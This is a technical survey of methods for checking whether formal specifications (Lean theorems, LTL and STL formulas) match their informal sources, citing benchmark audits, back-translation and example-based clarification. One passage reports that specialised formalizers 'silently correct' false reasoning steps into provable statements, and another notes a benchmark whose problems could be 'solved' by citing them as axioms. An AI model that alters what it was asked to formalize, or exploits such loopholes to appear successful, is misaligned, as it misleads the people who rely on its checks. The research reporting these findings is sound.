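Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of problem 480, but the proof relied on a formalization error, as the mathematician John Baez pointed out when correcting one of his own posts. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the Lean version required *m* ≠ 0 where it should have required *n* ≠ 0. To see how such an error can matter, take an invented example in which the claim is that |*x*ₘ₊ₙ − *x*ₘ| ≤ 1/*n* for infinitely many pairs *m*, *n* with *n* ≠ 0. If the condition is on *m* instead, *n* can be 0. The left side is then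 0, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so every pair with *n* = 0 satisfies the inequality.

Problem 124 was less clear-cut. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a November 2025 thread on the Lean community's chat server, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether Aristotle's proof was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem had to confirm the statement first, and that DeepMind's version seemed to have an issue. It had contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof did not use it. Bloom then explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question, a harder one in a 1996 paper and an easier one in two problem collections from 1997. Aristotle had proved the easier one. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it.

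In a third case, the mathematicians caught the error themselves. A *Sidon set* is a set in which no difference between two elements occurs twice. Problem 707 is whether every finite Sidon set can be extended to a perfect difference set modulo some *v*, in which every nonzero remainder occurs exactly once as a difference. (The set {0,1,3} is one modulo 7.) Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, noticed that the Lean version accidentally allowed *v* = 0, which makes the question one about ordinary integers because numbers never wrap around modulo 0. ChatGPT wrote their entire Lean proof, but they checked the statement themselves.

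A literal back-translation of problem 480 would have included "*m* is not zero", which an attentive reader could catch. For problem 707, it might have read "for some natural number *v*", and the reader would have had to remember that Lean counts 0 as a natural number. For problem 124, it would have matched the 1997 wording, so only someone who knew the 1996 paper could have objected. Sometimes the original statement is too vague to compare with a back-translation. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the website's wording of that problem was vague and Erdős's intention was unclear when Kevin Barreto announced Aristotle's proof in January 2026.

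### Statements written before the proof

Anyone who formalizes a problem after finding a proof may state what the proof shows rather than the original problem. Several major results of 2026 avoided this risk by using statements that were already in DeepMind's library. *Formal Conjectures* reports that formal proofs of existing statements confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on inverting polynomial maps and a solution of the Hopf problem on the six-dimensional sphere. OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time if an outside force acts on the fluid. Its Lean statement also came from the library, with changes only to notation and technical settings. The result establishes two of the four alternatives in the official prize problem.

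An older statement can still be wrong. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations in the library so far. Human reviewers have to approve every contribution, but an audit of a test set of 100 statements, none of them open problems, still found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven of the 14 had shifted slightly in meaning without getting easier, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended.

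Errors in the library can also spread to benchmarks that reuse its statements. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 open conjectures, took 50 of its statements from it. A program formalized the other 18, and one of the benchmark's authors reviewed each of them.

### Six errors and their back-translations

These simplified Lean statements show some typical errors. The two about a function *f* are versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. Both assume that *f* is continuous on the compact set *K*. Mohammad and Sheikh use both as examples.

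| Error | Lean | Literal back-translation | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction stops at zero | `(a b : ℕ) : a - b + b = a` | For all natural numbers a and b, a minus b plus b is a | For a = 2 and b = 3, the left side is 3 |
| Division by zero gives zero | `(x : ℝ) : x / x = 1` | For every real number x, x divided by x is 1 | For x = 0, the left side is 0 |
| Contradictory hypotheses | `0 < N` and `∀ M < N, ¬ Periodic W M` | N is positive, and W has no period smaller than N | Everything repeats after 0 steps, so 0 is always a period |
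| Missing hypothesis | `∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x` | K has a point where f is at least as large as at every point of K | False if K is empty |
| Misplaced quantifier | `∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x` | For every point y of K there is a point x of K where f is at least as large as at y | Always true, because x can be y |
| Unexpected library definition | `A ∈ G → A⁻¹ ∈ G`, and likewise for products; so `1 ∈ G` | If a nonempty set G of square matrices is closed under products and inverses, it contains the identity | Lean's inverse of a matrix that has none is the zero matrix, so G can contain just that |

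The misplaced quantifier is the only one of these errors that a reader can fully detect from the back-translation without further knowledge of Lean. The maximum is missing from the back-translation, and the claim is visibly trivial.

Back-translation can reveal a missing hypothesis only if the original statement mentions it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a Lean version of a linear algebra exercise that omits the exercise's condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. Comparing the exercise with an accurate back-translation exposes the omission. But the usual wording of the maximum theorem doesn't mention that *K* must be nonempty, because mathematicians take that for granted. A back-translation of the faithful version includes this extra condition, so it matches the usual wording less closely than a back-translation of the faulty version does, and a strict judge could reject the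 faithful version and accept the faulty one.

Readers need to know the definitions to catch the other errors. The contradictory hypotheses resemble a real error in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, and they read like an ordinary way of saying that *N* is the smallest period. The matrix example comes from *Beyond Compilation*, and its back-translation is nearly identical to the source statement. Readers who see the Lean code also have trouble with this example. When judging the formalization directly, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave it 10 out of 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6, while three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

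A back-translator that received the definitions, or a rule-based one with the right symbol table, could write "the inverse of *A*, or the zero matrix if *A* has no inverse". Even definitions may not be enough, because Lean fills in some details automatically. In another example from *Beyond Compilation*, a formalization by Claude Opus 5.5 was supposed to count the different groups of a certain kind with *n* elements. Lean compared the groups using its standard multiplication for numbers below *n* instead of each group's own, which made the count 1, although it should be 2 for *n* = 4. A back-translation has to start from Lean's fully expanded version of the statement to reveal this error.

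### Audits of benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such errors in five benchmarks, including miniF2F. They examined about 10,000 problems, counting 13 released versions separately. Their programs look for risky operations, such as division, and try to prove that these are safe, for instance that the denominator is never zero. If the proof fails, the programs issue a warning.

The program produced 4,833 warnings, many of them harmless. In 398 cases, it could certify a defect, usually by proving that the statement was false or that its hypotheses contradicted each other. Half of the 398 came from a single benchmark that declared its problems as axioms, which lets a prover "solve" a problem by citing it. The seven versions of miniF2F, each with at most 488 problems, had between 0 and 13 certified defects.

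To find errors of meaning, Ammanamanchi and colleagues had models judge problems directly instead of using back-translation. They collected 92 problems, mostly from reports of known errors, and asked the models about six kinds of error in each. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of what it flagged was a real error. It was much better at detecting missing content than mistranslated content. With about three false alarms for every real error it found, a person would still have to check most of the problems.

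Such defects can raise or lower a prover's score. Two provers solved none of 20 problems with certified defects. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. But scores on ProofNet fell when the same team switched to a version that Poiroux and colleagues had corrected, because some of the original statements were too weak and therefore too easy to prove.

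### Testing what follows from a statement

Mohammad and Sheikh measured the detection rates mentioned earlier on the DriftBench benchmark. At the same false-alarm rate, their own method caught 89.6% of the unfaithful statements, while back-translation caught 58.9%. Their method uses *probes*, which are claims that should or should not follow from the original theorem. A language model writes the probes in English and formalizes them, and Lean's automatic tools try to derive each one from the candidate statement.

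For example, a function that is continuous on a closed interval is also uniformly continuous there. Suppose the Lean version leaves out "closed". A good probe is the claim that 1/*x* is uniformly continuous on the open interval (0, 1). This claim is false but follows from the Lean statement, so the Lean statement must be wrong.

The test favoured the probes, because the method designs them by making the same kinds of changes to the original theorem as the rules that produced DriftBench's errors. But the method also did well on statements written by a model, where its chance-corrected agreement with experts was 0.77, compared with 0.58 for the direct judge. A full set of probes costs about six times as much as a back-translation, while an adaptive version costs twice as much.

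Back-translation could help catch one error that the probes missed. The theorem was that every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, meaning that it never sends two elements to the same place. The Lean version was about monoids, which are like groups except that elements need not have inverses. The monoid version is false, although Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change as a difference of convention that provability can't detect. One counterexample starts with the whole numbers from 0 up, combined by addition, and sends 0 to 0 and every positive number to 1, where the results are combined by taking the larger one. Only 0 goes to the neutral element, so the kernel is trivial, yet 1 and 2 go to the same place. A literal back-translation would contain the word "monoid" where the original theorem has "group".

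### Formalizers that correct their input

Researchers also use formalizers to check a language model's mathematical reasoning one step at a time, which requires the formalizer to preserve mistakes. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight systems do this. They took 12,784 correct reasoning steps and had GPT-5.2 change each one slightly to make it false. (By the average verdict of three models, 97.8% of the changes worked.) Each system formalized both versions, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute the results. Cornish and colleagues call it a *silent correction* when a formalizer turns a false step into a provable statement.

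One altered step concerned a number *x* with 3ˣ = 5 and had 51 in place of 45. A formalizer called Kimina made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the hypothesis was impossible and the false conclusion followed from it. In the unaltered version, Kimina correctly made *x* a real number.

All four specialised formalizers often made silent corrections, and those best at formalizing correct steps made them most often. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus made them much less often. Cornish and colleagues suspect that the specialised formalizers do this because they were trained to produce provable statements.

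This test does not use back-translation, and it detects only changes in whether a statement is true. As Cornish and colleagues point out, a formalizer that turned every correct step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score. Even a careless reader of the back-translations would notice those substitutions. Back-translation should also expose many silent corrections, because "*a* is greater than *c*" differs from an input in which *c* is greater than *a*. It would be less likely to expose Kimina's mistake, because the only sign of it is the word "natural".

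### Judges in place of experts

The two direct judges in *Beyond Compilation* usually agreed with human reviewers, again without back-translation. When two of the three reviewers agreed, the judges' verdict matched theirs in 93 to 96% of cases, and the third reviewer's matched in 80 to 98%. By that measure, the pair of judges was about as reliable as another human reviewer.

A judge's rejections become less reliable as formalizers improve, as GPT-5.2's grades for newer models showed. Suppose a judge, with or without back-translation, wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of a system's statements are unfaithful, 79% of the judge's rejections are correct. If only 1% are unfaithful, that share falls to 8%.

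Lean can expose some of a judge's mistakes. In nine cases where GPT-5.2 had graded two systems' versions of a theorem differently, Lean proved the two versions equivalent, so at least one grade in each case must have been wrong.

### Round trips across four proof assistants

Wu, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *ITPEVAL*, ran round trips on 100 miniF2F problems with five models. Each model formalized a problem, back-translated the result and re-formalized it. They did this for Lean, Isabelle, Rocq and HOL Light, another proof assistant. The table shows how many formalizations passed the type-checker, which tests whether a statement is well formed:

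| Proof assistant | First formalization | Re-formalization | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 53 of 491 (10.8%) | 56 of 493 (11.4%) | 36 |
| Isabelle | 42 of 489 (8.6%) | 21 of 490 (4.3%) | 10 |
| Rocq | 152 of 465 (32.7%) | 146 of 460 (31.7%) | 101 |
| HOL Light | 144 of 460 (31.3%) | 147 of 454 (32.4%) | 103 |

If both formal statements type-check, that is weak evidence that the meaning survived, because the type-checker never compares them with each other or with the original problem. A model could formalize a hard inequality as 2 + 2 = 4, describe that accurately in English, and formalize it again, and both statements would pass. Of the 56 Lean re-formalizations that passed, 20 came from first attempts that had failed. In those cases the model turned malformed Lean into English that it could formalize, possibly by guessing what the code was supposed to mean. Wu and colleagues call type-checking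 a coarse signal and the round trips exploratory.

*Beyond Compilation* gives a sense of how often formal statements can compile without being faithful. When GPT-5.2 could use Lean's error messages to revise its statements, the number that compiled rose from 54 to 203 out of 227, and the number that compiled but did not satisfy the judges rose from 9 to 76.

### Comparison with a reference

A stronger test is to prove that a formalization is equivalent to a trusted version of the same theorem. BEq, which the StepFun-Formalizer paper also uses, assumes one statement and tries to prove the other from it, then does the reverse. It allows only a limited set of proof steps so that a strong prover can't prove unrelated theorems equivalent.

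In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues applied a version of BEq to 322 well-formed Lean statements that models had translated from the other three proof assistants. The check established equivalence with the reference for 174 (54.0%). For another 16, it established only that the reference implied the translation, which suggests that the translation was too weak.

The remaining 132 were not necessarily wrong, because the limited proof search can fail on equivalent statements. *Beyond Compilation* ran a similar check on 183 pairs of statements that the judges had accepted, and it certified only 61.7% of them. An expert had also confirmed one statement in each pair. Most of those pairs were probably faithful, so the limited search may also explain much of the shortfall in ITPEval. BEq also needs a correct reference, which a new theorem doesn't have.

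### Disproofs and small cases

Without a reference, one can still try to prove the statement and its negation, or try it on small cases. DeepMind regularly runs its AlphaProof system on the library to look for proofs and disproofs, and most of what this turns up is misformalizations. Contributors also add simple facts that should hold if a definition is right, and the library contains 2,144 such tests. For the six errors above, the results would be roughly these:

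| Error | Attempted proof and disproof | Small cases | Literal back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | disproof | a = 2, b = 3 | hides it |
| Division | disproof | x = 0 | hides Lean's value for 0/0, though a reader may think of x = 0 |
| Contradictory hypotheses | suspiciously easy proof | no case satisfies them | hides it unless it explains "period" |
| Missing hypothesis | disproof | K empty | shows it if the request mentions the hypothesis |
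| Misplaced quantifier | suspiciously easy proof | none, since every case is true | shows it |
| Matrix inverse | disproof | G containing only the zero matrix | hides it |

The formal checks are better than a literal back-translation at catching errors hidden in Lean's definitions, because a prover works with the actual definitions. They are also more objective, since Lean can verify a disproof. But an attempted proof reveals an error only if the error makes the statement false or too easy to prove. In DriftBench, flagging every statement that Lean's automatic tools could not prove caught 62% of the missing hypotheses but only 18% of the errors about types.

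Wrong formalizations of open problems are even harder to catch. Attempts to prove or disprove a faithful version are expected to fail, but they will also fail on a wrong version that is just as difficult. Someone has to notice the error by reading the formalization, and a mathematician who doesn't know Lean would have to read a back-translation.

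## How do people use back-translations to settle what they meant?

Some requirements have two reasonable readings, and comparing texts can't show which one the author meant. Several systems therefore show the author a back-translation, or an example of what the specification allows, and wait for an answer.

### One question about an empty word

HumanEval/154 is the task about rotated words on which Dai and colleagues' two artificial languages differed. If *a* is "abc" and *b* is "ba", the answer is true, because rotating *b* gives "ab", which occurs in *a*. The answer is unclear when *b* is empty. One could argue that it is true because the empty word occurs inside every word, as it does in Python, or that it is false because a word without letters has no rotations to find.

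The paraphrase "true if some rotation of *b* occurs in *a*" fits both readings, and an author would probably approve it without noticing that the readings differ. A more useful question is "If *a* is 'abc' and *b* is empty, should the answer be true or false?" A solver can find this input, and the author can answer without knowing formal logic.

Dai and colleagues found this case while inspecting their results by hand, and they leave writing such questions automatically to future work. A disagreement doesn't prove that the requirement is ambiguous, since one of the specifications may be wrong. There is other evidence of ambiguity here, though, because HumanEval/154 is one of 20 tasks identified as ambiguous with every model in an earlier experiment. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) reports that experiment and uses a program to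 rewrite the requirement. A rewrite can remove the ambiguity, but it will reliably match what the requirement's author meant only if something else, such as an example in the task, indicates that meaning.

### Correcting one phrase at a time

Requirements about timing are often ambiguous. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses these requirements as conditions on a sequence of steps. G *a* means that *a* holds at every step, X *a* means that *a* holds at the next step, and *a* U *b* means that *a* holds until *b* does.

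*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that translates an English sentence into LTL and lists which phrase became which part of the formula. The user can edit, add or delete these pairs. The tool then gives the corrected pairs to the language model, which translates the whole sentence again.

One test sentence was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The tool translated the second half as X X *b*, which means exactly two steps later. The expert who wrote the sentence meant now or at the next step. Correcting that one pair fixed the whole formula. The sentence has at least two more readings, and this table shows what each allows if *a* holds only at step 0:

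| Reading | Formula for the second half | *b* only at step 0 | *b* only at step 1 | *b* only at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now or at the next step (the expert's) | *b* or X *b* | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Exactly two steps later (the tool's) | X X *b* | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| At both of the next two steps | X *b* and X X *b* | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| At one or both of the next two steps | X *b* or X X *b* | forbidden | allowed | allowed |

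A back-translation that repeated "in the next two steps" would fit all four rows.

Five experts wrote 36 test sentences that they expected a machine to find difficult, at least nine of them ambiguous. With Codex, the tool translated 16 correctly on the first attempt and 31 after at most three rounds of editing. Cosler and colleagues did the editing themselves and knew which formula each expert wanted. The result therefore shows that small corrections can repair a formula, but not that users would notice what needs correcting.

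Users also have to read fragments of LTL, which is easy to misunderstand. *Little Tricky Logic*, a study of researchers and learners, found several misconceptions about it. With the later tool in *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models* (Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel, 2024), users never check the complete formula, but they still have to check LTL fragments and how they fit together.

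The experts may also have made a mistake in formalizing one of the five sentences that editing did not fix. The sentence says that *a* must always hold, but allows two steps to recover if it fails. The expert's formula, as printed, requires only that *a* hold at two consecutive steps at some point, so it is satisfied even if *a* holds at the first two steps and never again. That can hardly be what the sentence means, and the problem is much easier to see from the sequence of steps than from the formula.

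### Choosing between short traces

ARTEMIS, which Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, describe, shows users such sequences, called traces, instead of formulas. It works in four stages:

1. A language model splits the requirement into phrases and translates each into several candidates. The candidates are in a restricted English that has a fixed translation into LTL.
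2. The user confirms that the split has not lost or added anything.
3. For one phrase at a time, a program looks for a trace that about half of the candidates allow.
4. The user accepts or rejects the trace, and ARTEMIS discards the candidates that disagree. It repeats the last two stages until no trace can separate the remaining candidates.

In the table above, the trace with *b* only at step 1 separates the four readings into two pairs, and a second trace distinguishes the two readings in whichever pair remains. If every trace halves the number of candidates, *n* candidates take about log₂ *n* questions. Experts sometimes found many plausible readings, as many as 64 for one requirement on a medical ventilator, which would take six questions. Halving isn't always possible. If no two candidates allow the same trace, rejecting a trace rules out only one of them.

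One real requirement states that exceeding sensor limits "shall latch an autopilot pullup" under certain conditions. The wording leaves unclear when the pullup must start and how long it must last. The language model produced nine candidates for this phrase, and three traces narrowed them to one, in which the pullup happens at the next step. These traces show only whether the pullup is on, so the user can ignore the sensors and the pilot.

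Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 requirements from fields such as aviation and health care. It needed at most 11 traces for any requirement, while LTLTalk, an earlier tool that compares candidates two at a time, needed up to 93. On average, LTLTalk needed 1.74 times as many traces as ARTEMIS, or 2.52 times as many when there were more than ten candidates. The traces averaged about three steps. Finding them took 19 seconds on average and about 40 minutes in the worst case.

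In this comparison, a program rather than a person accepted or rejected each trace according to an expert's formula, so every answer was right. A person who misjudged a trace could eliminate the intended formula.

The intended formula also has to be among the candidates. For 14% of the requirements, the language model had not produced a plausible formula after 1,000 attempts, and Mendoza and colleagues added the experts' formulas to the candidates before comparing the tools. Without those additions, a user could answer every question correctly and still end up with a wrong formula. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* describes a translator that keeps several readings of a sentence instead of choosing one, which should make the intended reading less likely to be missing.

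### Ten rounds of correction

The system in *Feedback Makes Perfect* uses signal temporal logic (STL), which adds measured quantities and time limits to temporal logic. It translates the whole formula into prose, and the user either accepts the description or writes a correction in ordinary language. After a correction, the translator tries again, for up to ten rounds.

For example, one requirement was that a projector's blackout blind stay closed for the next five minutes. The first back-translation described the blind as closed "at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user replied that the blind must stay closed throughout, and the second formula was correct.

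In the main experiment, language models played the user. They judged the back-translations of formulas for 500 requirements that experts had written, and wrote the corrections. These are the results for five of the seven translators:

| Translator | First formula correct | Accepted within ten rounds | Corrections per requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 8.34 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% | 5.34 |
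| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 0.19 |

The first column of percentages measures correctness, and the second measures acceptance. Acceptance doesn't guarantee correctness, but experts confirmed 629 of the 634 accepted formulas. The smallest model could hardly use the corrections.

For most requirements, the simulated user had only the requirement's text to represent the author's intent, so it could correct a bad translation but could not detect that the author had meant something else. For the other 43, which had missing information, it received a version completed by an expert to represent the intent.

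Two further experiments on a smaller set tested how much the quality of the feedback matters. In one, the translator learned only that its formula was wrong and that it should try again. In the other, the corrections were specific, but the system was set to accept wrong formulas 10% of the time. The table shows the share of final formulas that were correct:

| Translator | Specific corrections | "Wrong, try again" | Specific, with 10% false acceptance |
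|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.0% | 17.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 98.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 99.5% | 89.9% | 97.4% |

Without specific corrections, the models did little better than at their first attempt in the main experiment, so most of the gain comes from what the corrections contain. A 10% chance of false acceptance in each round adds up. If a translator is wrong in all ten rounds, the chance that the system accepts at least one of its formulas is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. False acceptance also makes the system look better. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of requirements with an accepted formula rose to 92.0% while the share with a correct one fell.

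### When the back-translation misleads

A wrong back-translation can lead a user to reject a correct formula. One requirement specified what a home battery should do whenever solar generation is greater than household demand. The first formula was correct, but the back-translator described "greater than" as "not equal to" in all ten rounds. The simulated user objected every time, and the session ended without an accepted formula.

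The opposite error seems to have occurred in another example, where a car's hazard lights must start flashing within half a second whenever the driver presses a switch or the car places an emergency call. The simulated user accepted the seventh formula, whose back-translation required both rules to hold. As printed, however, that formula has lost the operator for "at all times", so it applies only at the start. If the driver presses the switch a minute later, the lights can stay off. A single example with a late press would have revealed the problem.

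A third requirement was that a drone reach an altitude band within 40 seconds and stay there for five minutes. The simulated user rejected the first formula, which appears to be right. The formula accepted in the eighth round requires the drone to be outside the band until it is inside. The paper's definition of "until" requires both conditions to hold at the moment of arrival, so no flight can satisfy the formula. A solver could have detected the contradiction.

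### Would a person notice?

People also tried the system, using all seven translators on the same 40 requirements. They accepted a formula in 202 of the 280 sessions, including 154 of the 160 with the four strongest translators. People can evidently use such a system, but it is unclear how often they approved a wrong formula, because the experts checked the formulas that the models had accepted, not those that the participants had.

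People may misjudge a specification even after reading a back-translation of it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people specifications for an agent playing capture the flag on a grid and asked whether each one would keep the agent safe and let it complete its task. On average, participants were right only 45% of the time. According to MIT News, accuracy was about the same whether they saw a formula, a version closer to ordinary language or a decision tree. People with training in formal specifications did only slightly better but were much more confident. Participants generally trusted the specifications too much and overlooked ways the agent could lose.

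In *STL*, a follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), average accuracy was 65%. Active learning, a standard teaching method, made no significant difference, with or without feedback.

This task is harder than comparing a paraphrase with one's own request, because the participants had to work out the combined effect of several rules. But some faults appear only in that combined effect, such as the one in the harbour specification that let ships move only to where they already were. Making each rule easier to read may not be enough to reveal such a fault.

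### Prose and scenarios in a commercial product

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that turns a customer's documents, such as rules on staff benefits, into formal rules. Each formal rule can also have a version for people to read, which AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyDefinitionRule* describes as "often in natural language or simplified notation". AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains that a separate fidelity report measures how accurately the rules represent the source documents.

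The service can also generate scenarios, which AWS describes as sets of values that the rules allow. The customer evaluates these alongside the relevant rules. Suppose a policy reads "Full-time staff and staff with a year's service qualify for leave", and the formal rule wrongly requires both conditions. A prose version that copied the policy's wording would hide the mistake, but a scenario in which a part-time employee with two years' service does not qualify would expose it. If a test fails, AWS advises customers to find out whether the rules are wrong or the translation needs better descriptions of the variables.

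### Paraphrase or example?

A paraphrase is better than traces for finding large omissions. One requirement in *Feedback Makes Perfect* told a robot to wait in a room, pick up food, deliver it within two minutes and stay below a speed limit. The first formula covered only the waiting, and got that wrong. Anyone who read the back-translation could see that the other parts were missing. Traces would reveal this only if another candidate formula included those parts. A reply in words can also add information that no candidate contains, whereas accepting or rejecting a trace only chooses among existing candidates.

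An example is better than a paraphrase when the dispute concerns a boundary or when the paraphrase is as ambiguous as the requirement. It can also settle a convention that the author forgot to mention. In *Expecto*, Lee and Heo (2026) use a contest problem in which a bomb destroys every wall in its row and column, and the program has to find a grid position from which one bomb destroys all the walls. The sample answer for a single-cell grid places the bomb at (1,1), so the numbering starts at 1. Their system uses a solver to reject a specification that starts at 0, even before the rest of the specification is complete.

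But a correct example cannot show that a specification is too weak. Another system's specification for the same problem requires only that the bomb be somewhere on the grid, so the sample answer satisfies it. To see the fault, the author needs a wrong answer that the specification allows. For instance, on a two-by-two grid full of walls, this specification allows a program to report that a bomb at (1,1) destroys everything, although the wall at (2,2) would survive.

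The two methods therefore work best in sequence. The author first reads a paraphrase and corrects any large errors. A solver then looks for a simple input on which the remaining candidates differ, as Monty does before asking the programmer what should happen. If only one candidate remains, the solver can compare it with a stricter version, such as one that adds a frame condition. It is probably best to ask the author for the expected result before showing what the specification allows, since people tend to trust what they are shown.

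The answer covers only one case, so it also needs to be paraphrased as a general rule. In HumanEval/154, the requirement's writer might want "false" for "abc" and the empty word but "true" when both words are empty. A sentence such as "an empty *b* never counts as occurring in *a*" lets them check the rule, and once they approve it, they can add it to the requirement.
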